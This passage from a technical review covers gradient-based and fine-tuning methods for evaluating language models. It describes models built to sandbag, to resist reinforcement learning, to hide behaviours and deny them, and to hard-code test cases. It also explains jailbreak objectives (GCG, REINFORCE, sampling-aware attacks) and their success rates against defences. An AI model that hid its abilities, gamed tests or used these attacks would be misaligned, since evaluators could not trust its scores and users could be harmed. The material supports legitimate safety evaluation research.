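If the score is a weighted sum of the activations, w · h, the best δ of length ε points along w and raises the score by ε‖w‖. A random δ of the same length typically changes the score by only ε‖w‖/√d, where d is the number of entries. With 4,096 entries, the optimised change has about 64 times the effect. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) uses random changes of equal length as a comparison in training, and this comparison is also useful in evaluation. If random noise of length ε also makes the model misbehave, the model is fragile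 to changes of that size, and the optimiser has not found anything specific.

The choice of layer also affects whether a perturbation reveals a hidden ability. In *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) studied three models that they had made to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. In their account, early layers encode the decision to underperform along a single direction in the activations, and a later layer uses it. Resetting the activations along that direction to their honest value restores the full ability, but only at layers between the early ones and the later one. An evaluator who perturbed a single layer outside that range could miss an ability that a small change within it would have restored.

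### Fine-tuning as a test of hidden ability

Fine-tuning applies gradient steps to the weights, usually to make the model more likely to write a set of demonstrations. Low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA, adjusts far fewer numbers. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns, if B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the evaluator adjusts 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The run needs fewer computing resources, but the correction can still change behaviour a great deal.

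Researchers can measure how well fine-tuning reveals hidden abilities only in models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues made such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training a strong model to imitate a much weaker one unless the prompt contained a password. For coding, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter one. The larger model's score with the password showed how much performance an elicitation method should recover without it.

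On tasks with long answers, training repeatedly on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one category of maths problems also restored performance on the others, and some abilities returned even though a different password protected them.

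Good demonstrations are not always available, especially when the ability being tested exceeds the demonstrator's. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from the weaker Llama-7B, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far below their level with the password, and more demonstrations did not close the gap. An evaluator who can recognise a good answer but not write one can use reinforcement learning, which makes highly graded answers more likely. It recovered most of the coding ability but did worse in maths, where the locked model produced too few correct answers to reinforce. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Exploration Hacking* that models trained to avoid high-scoring answers can resist reinforcement learning altogether, while fine-tuning on good demonstrations still restores the ability.

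The 2024 locks were made by fine-tuning, which may hide an ability only superficially. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore also trained small models that were locked from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data, but the amount was still small. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with worked examples, training against refusals and fine-tuning on demonstrations, again on password-locked models. According to Jang and colleagues, the fine-tuning methods were generally the most effective.

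### Tampering compared with searches over text

Che and colleagues asked whether the same approach would expose abilities that developers had tried to remove. They assembled 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each trained with one of eight unlearning methods to forget hazardous biology. They tested each version against five attacks that change the input text and six that tamper with activations or weights. The original model scored 70% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. The table shows results for three of the eight unlearning methods.

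| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The first method looked almost perfect under text attacks, but tampering recovered nearly everything. The third method resisted both, but it damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluent text.

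On 64 of the 65 models, the better of low-rank and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best text attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private text attack that most of the researchers had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. The text attack did better on the other five, so a fine-tuning score is not a reliable upper limit on what text attacks can achieve. The main comparison probably also overstates the advantage of tampering, because GCG ran for only 10 to 50 steps, while a typical search runs for 500.

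### Auditing Games for Sandbagging

In all of these experiments the researchers knew that the model was hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) withheld that knowledge from the auditors in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. One team prepared five models and trained two of them, both versions of Llama-3.3-70B, to underperform by imitating a model with 8 billion parameters. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, while Oak underperformed only on cybersecurity exercises, and only when the description of its tools had the usual indentation. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were not trained to underperform, but two of them had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, meant to mislead the auditors.

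The auditors first had 160 person-hours to work without training the models or using gradients. They classified only Oak correctly, missing Cedar and giving each of the three honest models a probability above 90% of sandbagging. They then had another 80 hours in which they could fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations. This time they caught Cedar and cleared Maple, one of the honest models, but they missed Oak and still accused the other two honest models.

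Those totals understate what fine-tuning could do, because the auditors ran out of time to try it on Yew or on Oak's cybersecurity task. Taylor and colleagues ran further tests after revealing which models were which, and the table combines those results with the results from the game.

| Technique | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on one demonstration of the same task | Full recovery | Full recovery | Baobab gained 10 points on a science test |
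| Training on one demonstration of another task | Large gains in most cases | Almost no gain | The auditors' reference model gained 10 points on a reasoning test |
| Training against refusals | No gain | No gain | No gain |
| Changing the prompt | Little gain | 8 points on the cybersecurity task | Some gained more than Cedar |
| Adding random noise to the weights | Small, inconsistent gains | Small, inconsistent gains | Not a reliable way to tell them apart |

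Training on a single demonstration of the same task was the only technique that fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. It was less useful for identifying them, because honest models improved too. The auditors also picked the stage of training that scored best on the evaluation itself, so some gain was likely by chance alone. Among the methods that needed no training, the best evidence against Cedar came from probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect deception from a model's activations. The same probes also reacted to Baobab's double negatives.

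The main game had only three honest models, too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect, and recommend that developers fine-tune a model on the evaluation task before measuring a dangerous ability. The score after training is then useful even if nobody knows why the earlier score was lower. However, the locked models in their study may be easier to unlock than a model that worked out for itself when and how to underperform.

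### Has training revealed the ability or taught it?

Oak's score on the cybersecurity task rose by about 35 points after training on one demonstration, but its password raises the score by only 13, so much of the gain was probably ordinary improvement. Tic-tac-toe is a clearer case, because most models, honest or not, approached a perfect score after training on one game. The computer opponent always played the same way, so the model could win by repeating the demonstrated moves.

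*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) defines elicitation as making behaviour more likely when the model could already reach it, and creation as extending what the model can reach. Good demonstrations can do either. The distinction matters most for a model whose weights stay private, because its users cannot train it. If outsiders can fine-tune the model, an ability that one demonstration can teach is a risk even if the model could not reach it before.

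One control is to train the model so little, or on material so unrelated to the missing facts, that the training couldn't plausibly have taught them. In Che and colleagues' experiments, a single gradient step on 64 texts about harmless biology raised the hazardous-biology score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore performance after unlearning. Recovery after training on a few relevant examples is weaker evidence that the model had kept the knowledge, as the tic-tac-toe result shows.

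A second control is to give the same training to a model known to lack the ability. If that model improves as much, the training has taught the ability or some general skill, such as the answer format. The auditors' reference model partly served as this control. It gained 10 points on a reasoning test, which made the auditors less willing to treat a similar gain elsewhere as a sign of sandbagging. A suitable comparison model can be hard to find because it should learn as readily as the model under test.

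Evaluators can also test the model on material that the training did not cover. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied unlearning to facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They then retrained the model on 628 of the facts and tested it on 157 others. Models recovered at least 88% of their original accuracy, so unlearning had mostly hidden the facts. As Deeb and Roger state, this inference requires that the retraining not help a model that never knew either set.

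The 88% is a ratio of two accuracies, so it includes credit for guessing. If the original model scores 60% on four-option questions, random guessing would score about 25%, which counts as a recovery of 42%. A recovery of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, still well above chance.

Improvement on tasks a model wasn't trained on is more convincing evidence of hidden ability, but a lack of improvement on them is less informative. Training Cedar on a science question raised its cybersecurity score by 17 points, and it would be hard to argue that the question taught Cedar cybersecurity. The same kind of test found nothing in Oak, because Oak's lock covered only one task and training on other tasks did not remove it.

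Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to measure how much the training had to supply. Their quantity is

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n · L_test

where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on the i-th training example just before it learns from that example, n is the number of examples and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new ones. Measured in bits, it estimates how much useful information the model absorbed from the data.

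Suppose two models learn to answer yes-or-no questions from 1,000 examples. Both start by guessing, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first model's loss drops to 0.1 after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. The second model's loss drops only after 500 examples, so its EDL is 450 bits. Their final accuracy is the same, but the first model is much more likely to have had the ability before training. A low EDL doesn't prove that it did, because a simple rule also takes few bits to teach.

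### From internal changes back to text

A harmful soft prompt or change to the activations may match no text that a user could type. With representation rerouting, tampering raised the biology score to 66% and text attacks only to 28%. Either no text does much better than 28%, or the text searches were too weak to find it, and the scores alone cannot distinguish the two. (Images are an exception, since a user can send finely adjusted pixels to a model that accepts them.)

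A failed internal search would be more useful if it implied that text attacks would fail too. Che and colleagues borrow a principle from engineering, in which designers test a structure against loads well above those it will carry. If a model withstands changes more powerful than any input, it should withstand real inputs as well. Let A be the set of permitted inputs and B a larger set that includes them. Then

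max R over A ≤ max R over B

because the maximum over B takes every member of A into account. But a search over B finds only a lower bound, r, so to say anything about text the evaluator needs a reason to think that r is within some margin γ of the maximum over B. No permitted text can then score above r + γ. If r is 0.2 and γ is 0.1, the worst text scores at most 0.3. If γ is unknown, a score of 0.2 is compatible with a text that scores 0.9.

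The larger set must also contain the smaller one. Soft prompts meet this condition, since any string of 20 tokens is also a sequence of 20 vectors. Bounded changes to the activations of one prompt cover another prompt only if its activations lie within ε of the first prompt's, and those of a reworded request may lie further away. A short fine-tuning run is not guaranteed to reproduce the effect of every prompt, so for fine-tuning the argument rests on what has been observed in practice.

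An evaluator can ensure that a soft-prompt search does at least as well as the text search by starting it from the best text already found and keeping the best point it reaches, though this does not provide γ. The search may still converge on one kind of harm and miss others. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that existing activation searches produce a narrow range of behaviour because they optimise one change towards one harmful target. Its method instead optimises a set of changes together.

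Among the 65 models that Che and colleagues tested, those more vulnerable to changes in embeddings or activations also tended to be more vulnerable to text attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the result of the worst text attack raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. However, all 65 models came from the same original model, and tampering results on one biology test did little to predict performance on a different one from the UK AI Security Institute.

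## What should the optimiser be asked to find?

Ideally, an evaluator would search for the input that maximises the average harm of the model's answers,

J(x) = Σ p(y | x) · r(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to input x, and r(y) is a harm score between 0 and 1. In large evaluations r usually comes from an automatic judge, a second language model that labels answers as harmful or harmless.

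Even estimating this score takes a lot of compute. An answer of 500 tokens takes 500 runs of the model, so scoring each of the 512 swaps in a GCG step by one full answer would take 256,000 runs instead of 512. The score also has no direct gradient, because the answers are sampled. According to *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Wichers, Denison and Beirami worked around the missing gradient in 2024 by passing blends of tokens to the judge, then backpropagating through both models. Most evaluators leave the judge out of the search and minimise the target loss instead.

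### The compliant opening

The target text is usually a compliant opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. Let q be the probability of that opening, a the chance that an answer is harmful if it starts that way, and b the chance if it starts in any other way. The overall chance of a harmful answer is

q · a + (1 − q) · b

but the target loss, −log q, depends only on q. The table gives invented figures for two prompts.

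| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the opening (q) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Target loss | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| Chance of harm after the opening (a) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of harm after any other start (b) | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Overall chance of a harmful answer | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The search selects prompt B, even though it is much less likely than prompt A to produce harm. With prompt B, the model usually agrees and then refuses. With prompt A, most of the harm (0.32 of the 0.50) comes from answers that start with other words, which the loss does not count.

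*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* includes an example of the first problem. GCG found a string that gave the compliant opening a probability above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model then completed the answer harmlessly.

The opening is a good stand-in for full compliance only if a model that starts to comply tends to continue. Developers can train that tendency away, and they can also make the standard openings unlikely. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) cites R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG. R2D2 holds up fairly well against other searches that use the same target phrases, but not against PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the prompt. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that one phrase has become hard to produce.

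Some models rarely open with the target phrase even when they comply with a request. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues measured the phrase's loss on a harmless request for a blog post and found large differences between models, with very high values for several that had extra safety training. A search must reduce the loss further on those models, which makes them look more robust than they are. One remedy, AdvPrefix, selects an opening to suit each model. It raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 35% to 70%.

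A small mistake in the target can also lower the success rate. Llama 2 starts every answer with a white-space token that is invisible in printed text. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues found that GCG succeeded on 91% of requests within 250 steps when the target included this token, and on 63% when it didn't.

### Rewarding the model's own answers

The REINFORCE objective goes back to J(x) and estimates its gradient without differentiating the judge. It takes its name from a reinforcement-learning method published in 1992. The slope of a probability equals the probability times the slope of its logarithm, so

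∇J = Σ r(y) · ∇p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x) · r(y) · ∇log p(y | x)

The last expression is an average over the answers the model gives, so a few sampled answers can estimate it. The judge only has to supply a number for each answer. With K sampled answers, the estimate is, up to a constant factor,

Σ (rᵢ − bᵢ) · ∇log p(yᵢ | x)

where rᵢ is the score of answer i and bᵢ is the average score of the other K − 1 answers. Subtracting bᵢ makes the estimate less noisy. In effect, every sampled answer becomes a target, with a weight that says whether to make it more or less likely.

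If four answers score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the first has a weight of 0.8 and the others about −0.27 each. The search then makes the first answer more likely and the others less likely. If all four score 0, as usually happens at the start with a model that refuses everything, every weight is 0 and the search has no direction.

*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* deals with this by adding a small constant to bᵢ and by choosing the answers deliberately. The method uses up to four:

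- the standard compliant opening, with a score of at least 0.5 whatever the judge says
- the greedy answer, which takes the most likely token at every step
- one randomly sampled answer
- the most likely harmful answer found so far in the search.

Only one of these is a random draw, so the estimate is biased, but the bias seems to be useful. On Llama 3 8B, GCG's success rate stayed near 35% when the random answer was added to the standard opening. Adding the stored harmful answer raised it to 56%, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73%. In one run, a random answer was harmful at step 7 and the greedy answer at step 17. After that, the standard opening became less likely again because the search had found a better target.

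The main experiments tested small open-weight models from 2023 and 2024 on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark. The table gives attack success rates under each objective for GCG and for projected gradient descent (PGD) on blends of tokens.

| Model | GCG, opening | GCG, REINFORCE | PGD, opening | PGD, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% | 56% | 82% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% | 54% | 84% |
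| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% | 17% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% | 57% | 69% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% | 87% | 94% |

A better opening can achieve much of the same gain. On Llama 3 8B, GCG with an AdvPrefix opening reached 70%, close to REINFORCE's 73% with the standard opening, and the two together reached 81%. The objective mattered more on a version of the model with circuit breakers, a defence that trains a model to produce incoherent text when it begins to deal with unsafe content. Without REINFORCE, the attack succeeded on 2% of requests with the standard opening and 14% with the AdvPrefix opening. With REINFORCE, it succeeded on 23% and 48%. An evaluator who tried only the standard opening without REINFORCE would have concluded that the defence was almost perfect.

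REINFORCE slows each GCG step from about 1.3 seconds on an H100 graphics processor to between 2.6 seconds, when the answers are short refusals, and 13.2 seconds, when they are long and harmful. It still did better than standard GCG on Llama 3 8B for most running times. The improvement came mainly from using the new objective to choose among the swaps GCG tested, since GCG did about as well when it used the old loss's gradient to shortlist them.

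### Sampling many answers

REINFORCE raises the average harm, but a model with millions of users gives millions of answers, and some will be far worse than average. If a prompt has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, a single test will probably miss it, but the chance of at least one harmful answer in 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Tail-aware evaluation therefore scores a prompt by the worst of n answers:

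E[max(r(y₁), …, r(yₙ))]

where E stands for the average over repeated draws of n answers. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, treat the choice of n as a question of budget. For GCG, one step of optimisation takes as much computation as sampling 92 answers of 256 tokens each. A search of 250 steps thus costs as much as 23,000 answers, yet the usual procedure samples only one answer at the end.

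Researchers ran five existing attacks on four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompt from every step, sampled many answers to each prompt and scored the answers with StrongREJECT, an automatic judge. They could then work out what any division of computation between steps and samples would have achieved. Replacing some steps with samples raised the success rate by up to 37 percentage points for the same computation, or matched the original attack's success with up to 100 times less.

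These figures are best cases. An earlier version of the paper, *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks* (2025), reports that the computation needed to attack Llama 3.1 8B fell by a factor of about 138 for GCG, but only 9 for AutoDAN, which evolves prompts from hand-written templates, and 3 for PAIR. That version gives the largest gain in success rate as 35 percentage points in one place and 48 in another.

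The next table shows GCG after 250 steps. A request counts as a success if any of the sampled answers scores above 0.5. Sampling the extra 49 answers takes about half as much compute as one GCG step.

| Model | Opening, 1 answer | Opening, 50 answers | Entropy, 1 answer | Entropy, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20% | 87% | 6% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 79% | 29% | 84% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2% | 11% | 1% | 7% |
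| Llama 2 7B, trained to recover after a compliant start | 4% | 52% | 1% | 55% |

Gemma 3 1B looks safer than Llama 3.1 8B with one answer but less safe with 50. The last model looks almost fully robust with one answer but fails on half the requests with 50.

The entropy columns refer to an objective that has no target text. It maximises

H = −Σ p(t) log p(t)

where p(t) is the probability of each permitted first token t of the answer. A model that is about to refuse puts nearly all its probability on a few first tokens, so H is low. Raising H spreads the probability over many possible starts, and some of these lead to compliance. This does little for a single answer but works about as well as the compliant opening with 50, except against circuit breakers. It also works sooner: after five steps on Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 64% of requests with 50 answers, compared with 46% for the opening.

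Optimisation is still useful when many answers are sampled. With no added string, sampling 50 answers to each request broke Llama 3.1 8B on 46% of requests, and sampling 1,000 broke it on 65%, compared with the 79% and 84% that GCG reached with 50. But Beyer, Scholten and colleagues found that GCG worked mainly by making refusals rarer, while the answers that were not refusals became no more harmful as the search went on. This was also true of REINFORCE, even though its score rewards harm directly, and the researchers could not explain why. A search can therefore show that a model will comply without finding anything close to the most harmful answer the model could give.

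### Errors of automatic judges

All these success rates depend on the judge, and its mistakes matter more when an evaluator samples many answers. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent. If an evaluator samples 50 answers to a request that the model always handles safely, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real errors are probably not independent because, as *ATTCK-R* (2026) points out, a judge that misreads one conversation may misread others like it. False alarms would then cluster on fewer requests, but a second flagged answer would be weaker confirmation of the first.

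*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels on answers from four models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. The HarmBench judge, for example, correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to unmodified requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

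People labelled only answers that StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would recognise. The result therefore applies to flagged answers, which determine an attack success rate, and does not mean that judges are wrong about half of all answers. The labels also measured willingness to comply, so an answer with useless instructions could still count as harmful. Testing whether answers would help someone cause harm requires a stricter standard.

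*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. If a judge flags an answer for 80% of requests and its precision is 50%, the corrected rate is 40%. In one comparison, Best-of-N, which tries up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction. Sampling more answers gives an attack more chances to find one that the judge wrongly flags as harmful.

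An optimiser that uses the judge's score can exploit the judge's errors more directly, because text wrongly scored as harmful earns the same reward as harmful text. This happened with the neural toxicity classifier in Jones and colleagues' early audits. The REINFORCE experiments with PGD, which used one judge during the search and another for the final test, show signs of the same problem. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the success rate was 96% according to the search judge and 70% according to the test judge, for answers of the same length. With the compliant opening, where the search used no judge, the rates were 66% and 58%. The gap grew from 8 points to 26 when the search optimised for one judge's score. The GCG experiments could not reveal such a gap, because they used the same judge for both the search and the final test.

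Judges also miss harmful answers. In *MetaBreak* (2025), a judge from the SORRY-Bench benchmark missed answers that began with harmful content and ended with a refusal, apparently because it gave too much weight to the ending. During a search, an error like this can lower the final count and also cause the search to discard a prompt that works and continue from a worse one. Checking the final answers by hand will not recover the discarded prompt.

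Consistency is a poor test of a judge, because a judge can make the same mistake every time and several judges can share it. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. The more consistent judge did have fewer false alarms in *LatentBreak* (2025), where success rates from the HarmBench judge barely changed over three random seeds and those from a GPT-4 judge varied more.

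Better checks use information that the search did not have. An evaluator can score the final answers with a different judge and have people read a sample. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues suggest a sample of about 100 answers for each new attack or defence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. If the judge's precision is 50% and its errors are independent, there is a 97% chance that at least one of five flagged answers is truly harmful.

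### Small datasets and test settings

Most public sets of harmful requests contain 100 to 500 prompts, and many studies use only part of a set. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 42% to 58%. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of requests, and judge errors and randomness in the answers add more.

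Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues show how these problems can change a conclusion. They re-examined a 2024 comparison in which a judge scored how often OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted 313 harmful prompts. By their reading of the published chart, o1 resisted 87.5% and Claude 78.9%, a difference that would arise by chance only about 4 times in 1,000 if the models were equally robust. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The judge underestimated both models, but Claude by more. Adding more prompts would not have reduced this bias.

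Changing only the judge can shift results by a similar amount. On about 5.3 million answers from 25 models, attack success rates under the HarmBench judge and StrongREJECT differed by up to 25 percentage points for a single attack and up to 24 for a single model.

Sampling settings also affect the success rate. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and greedy decoding removes the randomness. When Beyer, Scholten and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each unmodified request on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was highest at a temperature near 1. At lower temperatures the model tended to repeat the same refusals, and at higher ones its answers became incoherent. An evaluator who tests only greedy answers is measuring a setting that few chatbot users encounter.

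Details that seem unrelated to the attack can change the success rate as much as a new objective does. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat format, filter for forbidden tokens and numerical precision of the weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.

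## How are gradient-based methods used in current audits, and what access do they need?

An audit examines one model for behaviour that its developer has missed or has not disclosed. In 2025 and 2026, auditors have mainly questioned the model, either directly or through an automated investigator agent, a second language model that plans the questions, reads the answers and reports its conclusions. Auditors who can see activations also use interpretability tools to help work out what the model represents internally. Gradients play a smaller part. Auditors use them to fine-tune a model so that it shows abilities it may be hiding, as in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, and to search for inputs that defeat a particular safeguard.

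A search such as GCG optimizes a score, so the auditor must already know which behaviour to look for, whereas an investigator agent can start without a hypothesis.

### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools for auditors who do not know what a model is hiding. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents that described it. All were then trained not to confess. Half were trained only to imitate evasive answers, and the other half were also penalised for confessing.

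The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The table gives success rates averaged over all 56 models, with 16 runs per model for each set-up.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
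|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the target writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words the tool supplies | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In each, another language model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time. When the investigator had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than chat alone. These tools also need more than an ordinary chat window, because the auditor has to control the raw text the model receives.

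The five white-box tools did less well. Two steer activations, and the others are sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (which converts a middle layer's activations into token predictions) and activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words). On the models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models with the tougher training, they lowered it by almost 4 percentage points.

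None of the 13 set-ups used gradient-based search. The steering tools take the difference between the model's activations on contrasting texts and add it to the model's activations, while the other white-box tools read activations from a forward pass. The ranking therefore shows how useful activations were to this investigator but provides no evidence about gradient search.

An investigator could use GCG to test a hypothesis, but finding the right hypothesis was often the hard part. For example, one target cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked up features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

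### Testing one safeguard with GCG

A gradient search is more useful when a developer makes a specific claim, such as that users cannot bring back a behaviour that training has suppressed. Africa and Holmes (2026) tested such a claim about their own method in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*.

The method builds on inoculation prompting, which developers use when their training data contains harmful examples. They precede each of those examples with a system prompt that asks for the harmful behaviour. The model learns to associate the behaviour with the prompt and shows it much less when the prompt is absent. However, the prompt is ordinary English, so a user can type it and bring the behaviour back. Africa and Holmes replaced the prompt with a new token, which they trained to stand for the behaviour. They deleted the token from the vocabulary before deployment, so users cannot type it.

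The unwanted behaviour was dangerous advice about extreme sports or personal finance. Africa and Holmes first tried 21 hand-written prompts on protected versions of Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B and OLMo-3.1-32B. No prompt raised the danger score (on a scale from 0 to 1) more than 0.02 above that of the original model, which had no harmful training.

They then used GCG to look for prompts that people might not think of. The search adjusted a system prompt s of 20 tokens to maximise

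M(s) = Σ [log p(yᵢ⁺ | s, xᵢ) − log p(yᵢ⁻ | s, xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is a user's request, yᵢ⁺ is the first 48 tokens of a reckless answer, and yᵢ⁻ is the corresponding part of a safe one. Because of the subtraction, a prompt gains nothing by making both answers more likely. Each step used four requests from a set of 64 and tested 64 single-token swaps, drawn from the 128 tokens with the most promising slopes at each position. The search accepted only printable characters and prompts that re-encode to the same tokens. After 250 steps, it kept the prompt that scored best on 32 other requests. A full run tests 16,000 swaps, one-sixteenth of the number in the standard GCG search that Zou and colleagues used.

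Africa and Holmes ran the search on three versions of each model: the original, one inoculated with the English prompt, and one inoculated with the deleted token. The two inoculated versions were trained on the same harmful and harmless examples. The search produced three prompts for each model and topic, and every version answered 50 requests four times under each prompt. A judge model then rated how dangerous each answer was and whether a novice might believe it. The table gives the share of answers that were both dangerous and believable, under whichever of the three prompts gave the highest share.

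| Topic and model | Original | English prompt | Deleted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, Qwen | 15.0% | 21.5% | 4.0% |
| Sports, Gemma | 4.5% | 78.0% | 70.5% |
| Sports, OLMo | 15.5% | 75.0% | 41.5% |
| Finance, Qwen | 3.5% | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Finance, Gemma | 11.0% | 60.5% | 52.5% |
| Finance, OLMo | 8.0% | 50.0% | 24.5% |

The search restored the behaviour on Gemma almost as fully as if the developer had used the English prompt, and about half as fully on OLMo. It failed to restore the behaviour on Qwen. On OLMo, the gradient-based search did better than the best hand-written prompt, which left the protected models within 4 points of the original on the same measure.

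Africa and Holmes designed this measure after seeing the results of the search, and it affects the conclusion. On sports, the protected Gemma model scores 0.75 for danger alone and the original scores 0.94, so the protected model looks safer by that score. There is good reason to require believable answers as well, because most of the original model's dangerous answers were too absurd for anyone to follow.

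All 18 prompts asked for wrong or misleading advice, in fragments mixed with unreadable tokens. They did not recreate the effect of the deleted token, since the activations they produced stayed far from those the token produces. The protected model could still give reckless advice if asked directly enough. By contrast, prompts from the same kind of search produced believable dangerous advice in at most 2.5% of answers from models trained with GRAFT, which confines harmful learning to separate weights and then deletes them. GRAFT also removed much of what the training was meant to teach. The Gemma model was supposed to learn to include historical background in answers about sports, but it did so in 13% of them, compared with 89% for the version with the deleted token.

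Africa and Holmes also checked whether the search could bring the behaviour back where they knew a prompt could. They used the version inoculated in English, in which typing the English prompt restores the behaviour. The search passed this check for four of the six pairs of model and topic. For Qwen on sports, it reached only 21.5%, although a hand-written prompt raises the share by at least 35 points. The search's failure against the deleted token is therefore weaker evidence on sports than on finance, where it reached 69% against the English version.

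### What developers and institutes disclose

Holmes works at the UK AI Security Institute, so government researchers run gradient searches, at least on open-weight models. Developers disclose few such searches in their system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In its cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic bases its main statement about alignment on an automated behavioural audit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) groups robustness tests under jailbreaks and prompt injection, which are kinds of attack rather than search methods.

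Some disclosed tests adapt to the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities*, Anthropic uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model over as many as 200 attempts. This training can use gradients through the attacker's weights, but it needs only responses from the model under test. The UK AI Security Institute has published an automated attack on deployed safeguards that needs no gradients, only to know whether the system blocks each input.

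Anthropic has disclosed more about activations. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes methods that steer the model along directions linked to emotions and translate its activations into words. In the work it describes, Anthropic used gradients for attribution, which estimates how much each internal feature contributed to an output, and not for search.

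Developers may well run more gradient searches than they publish. They can compute gradients on their own models at any time, and they have good reason to keep a working attack private.

### The dispute over access

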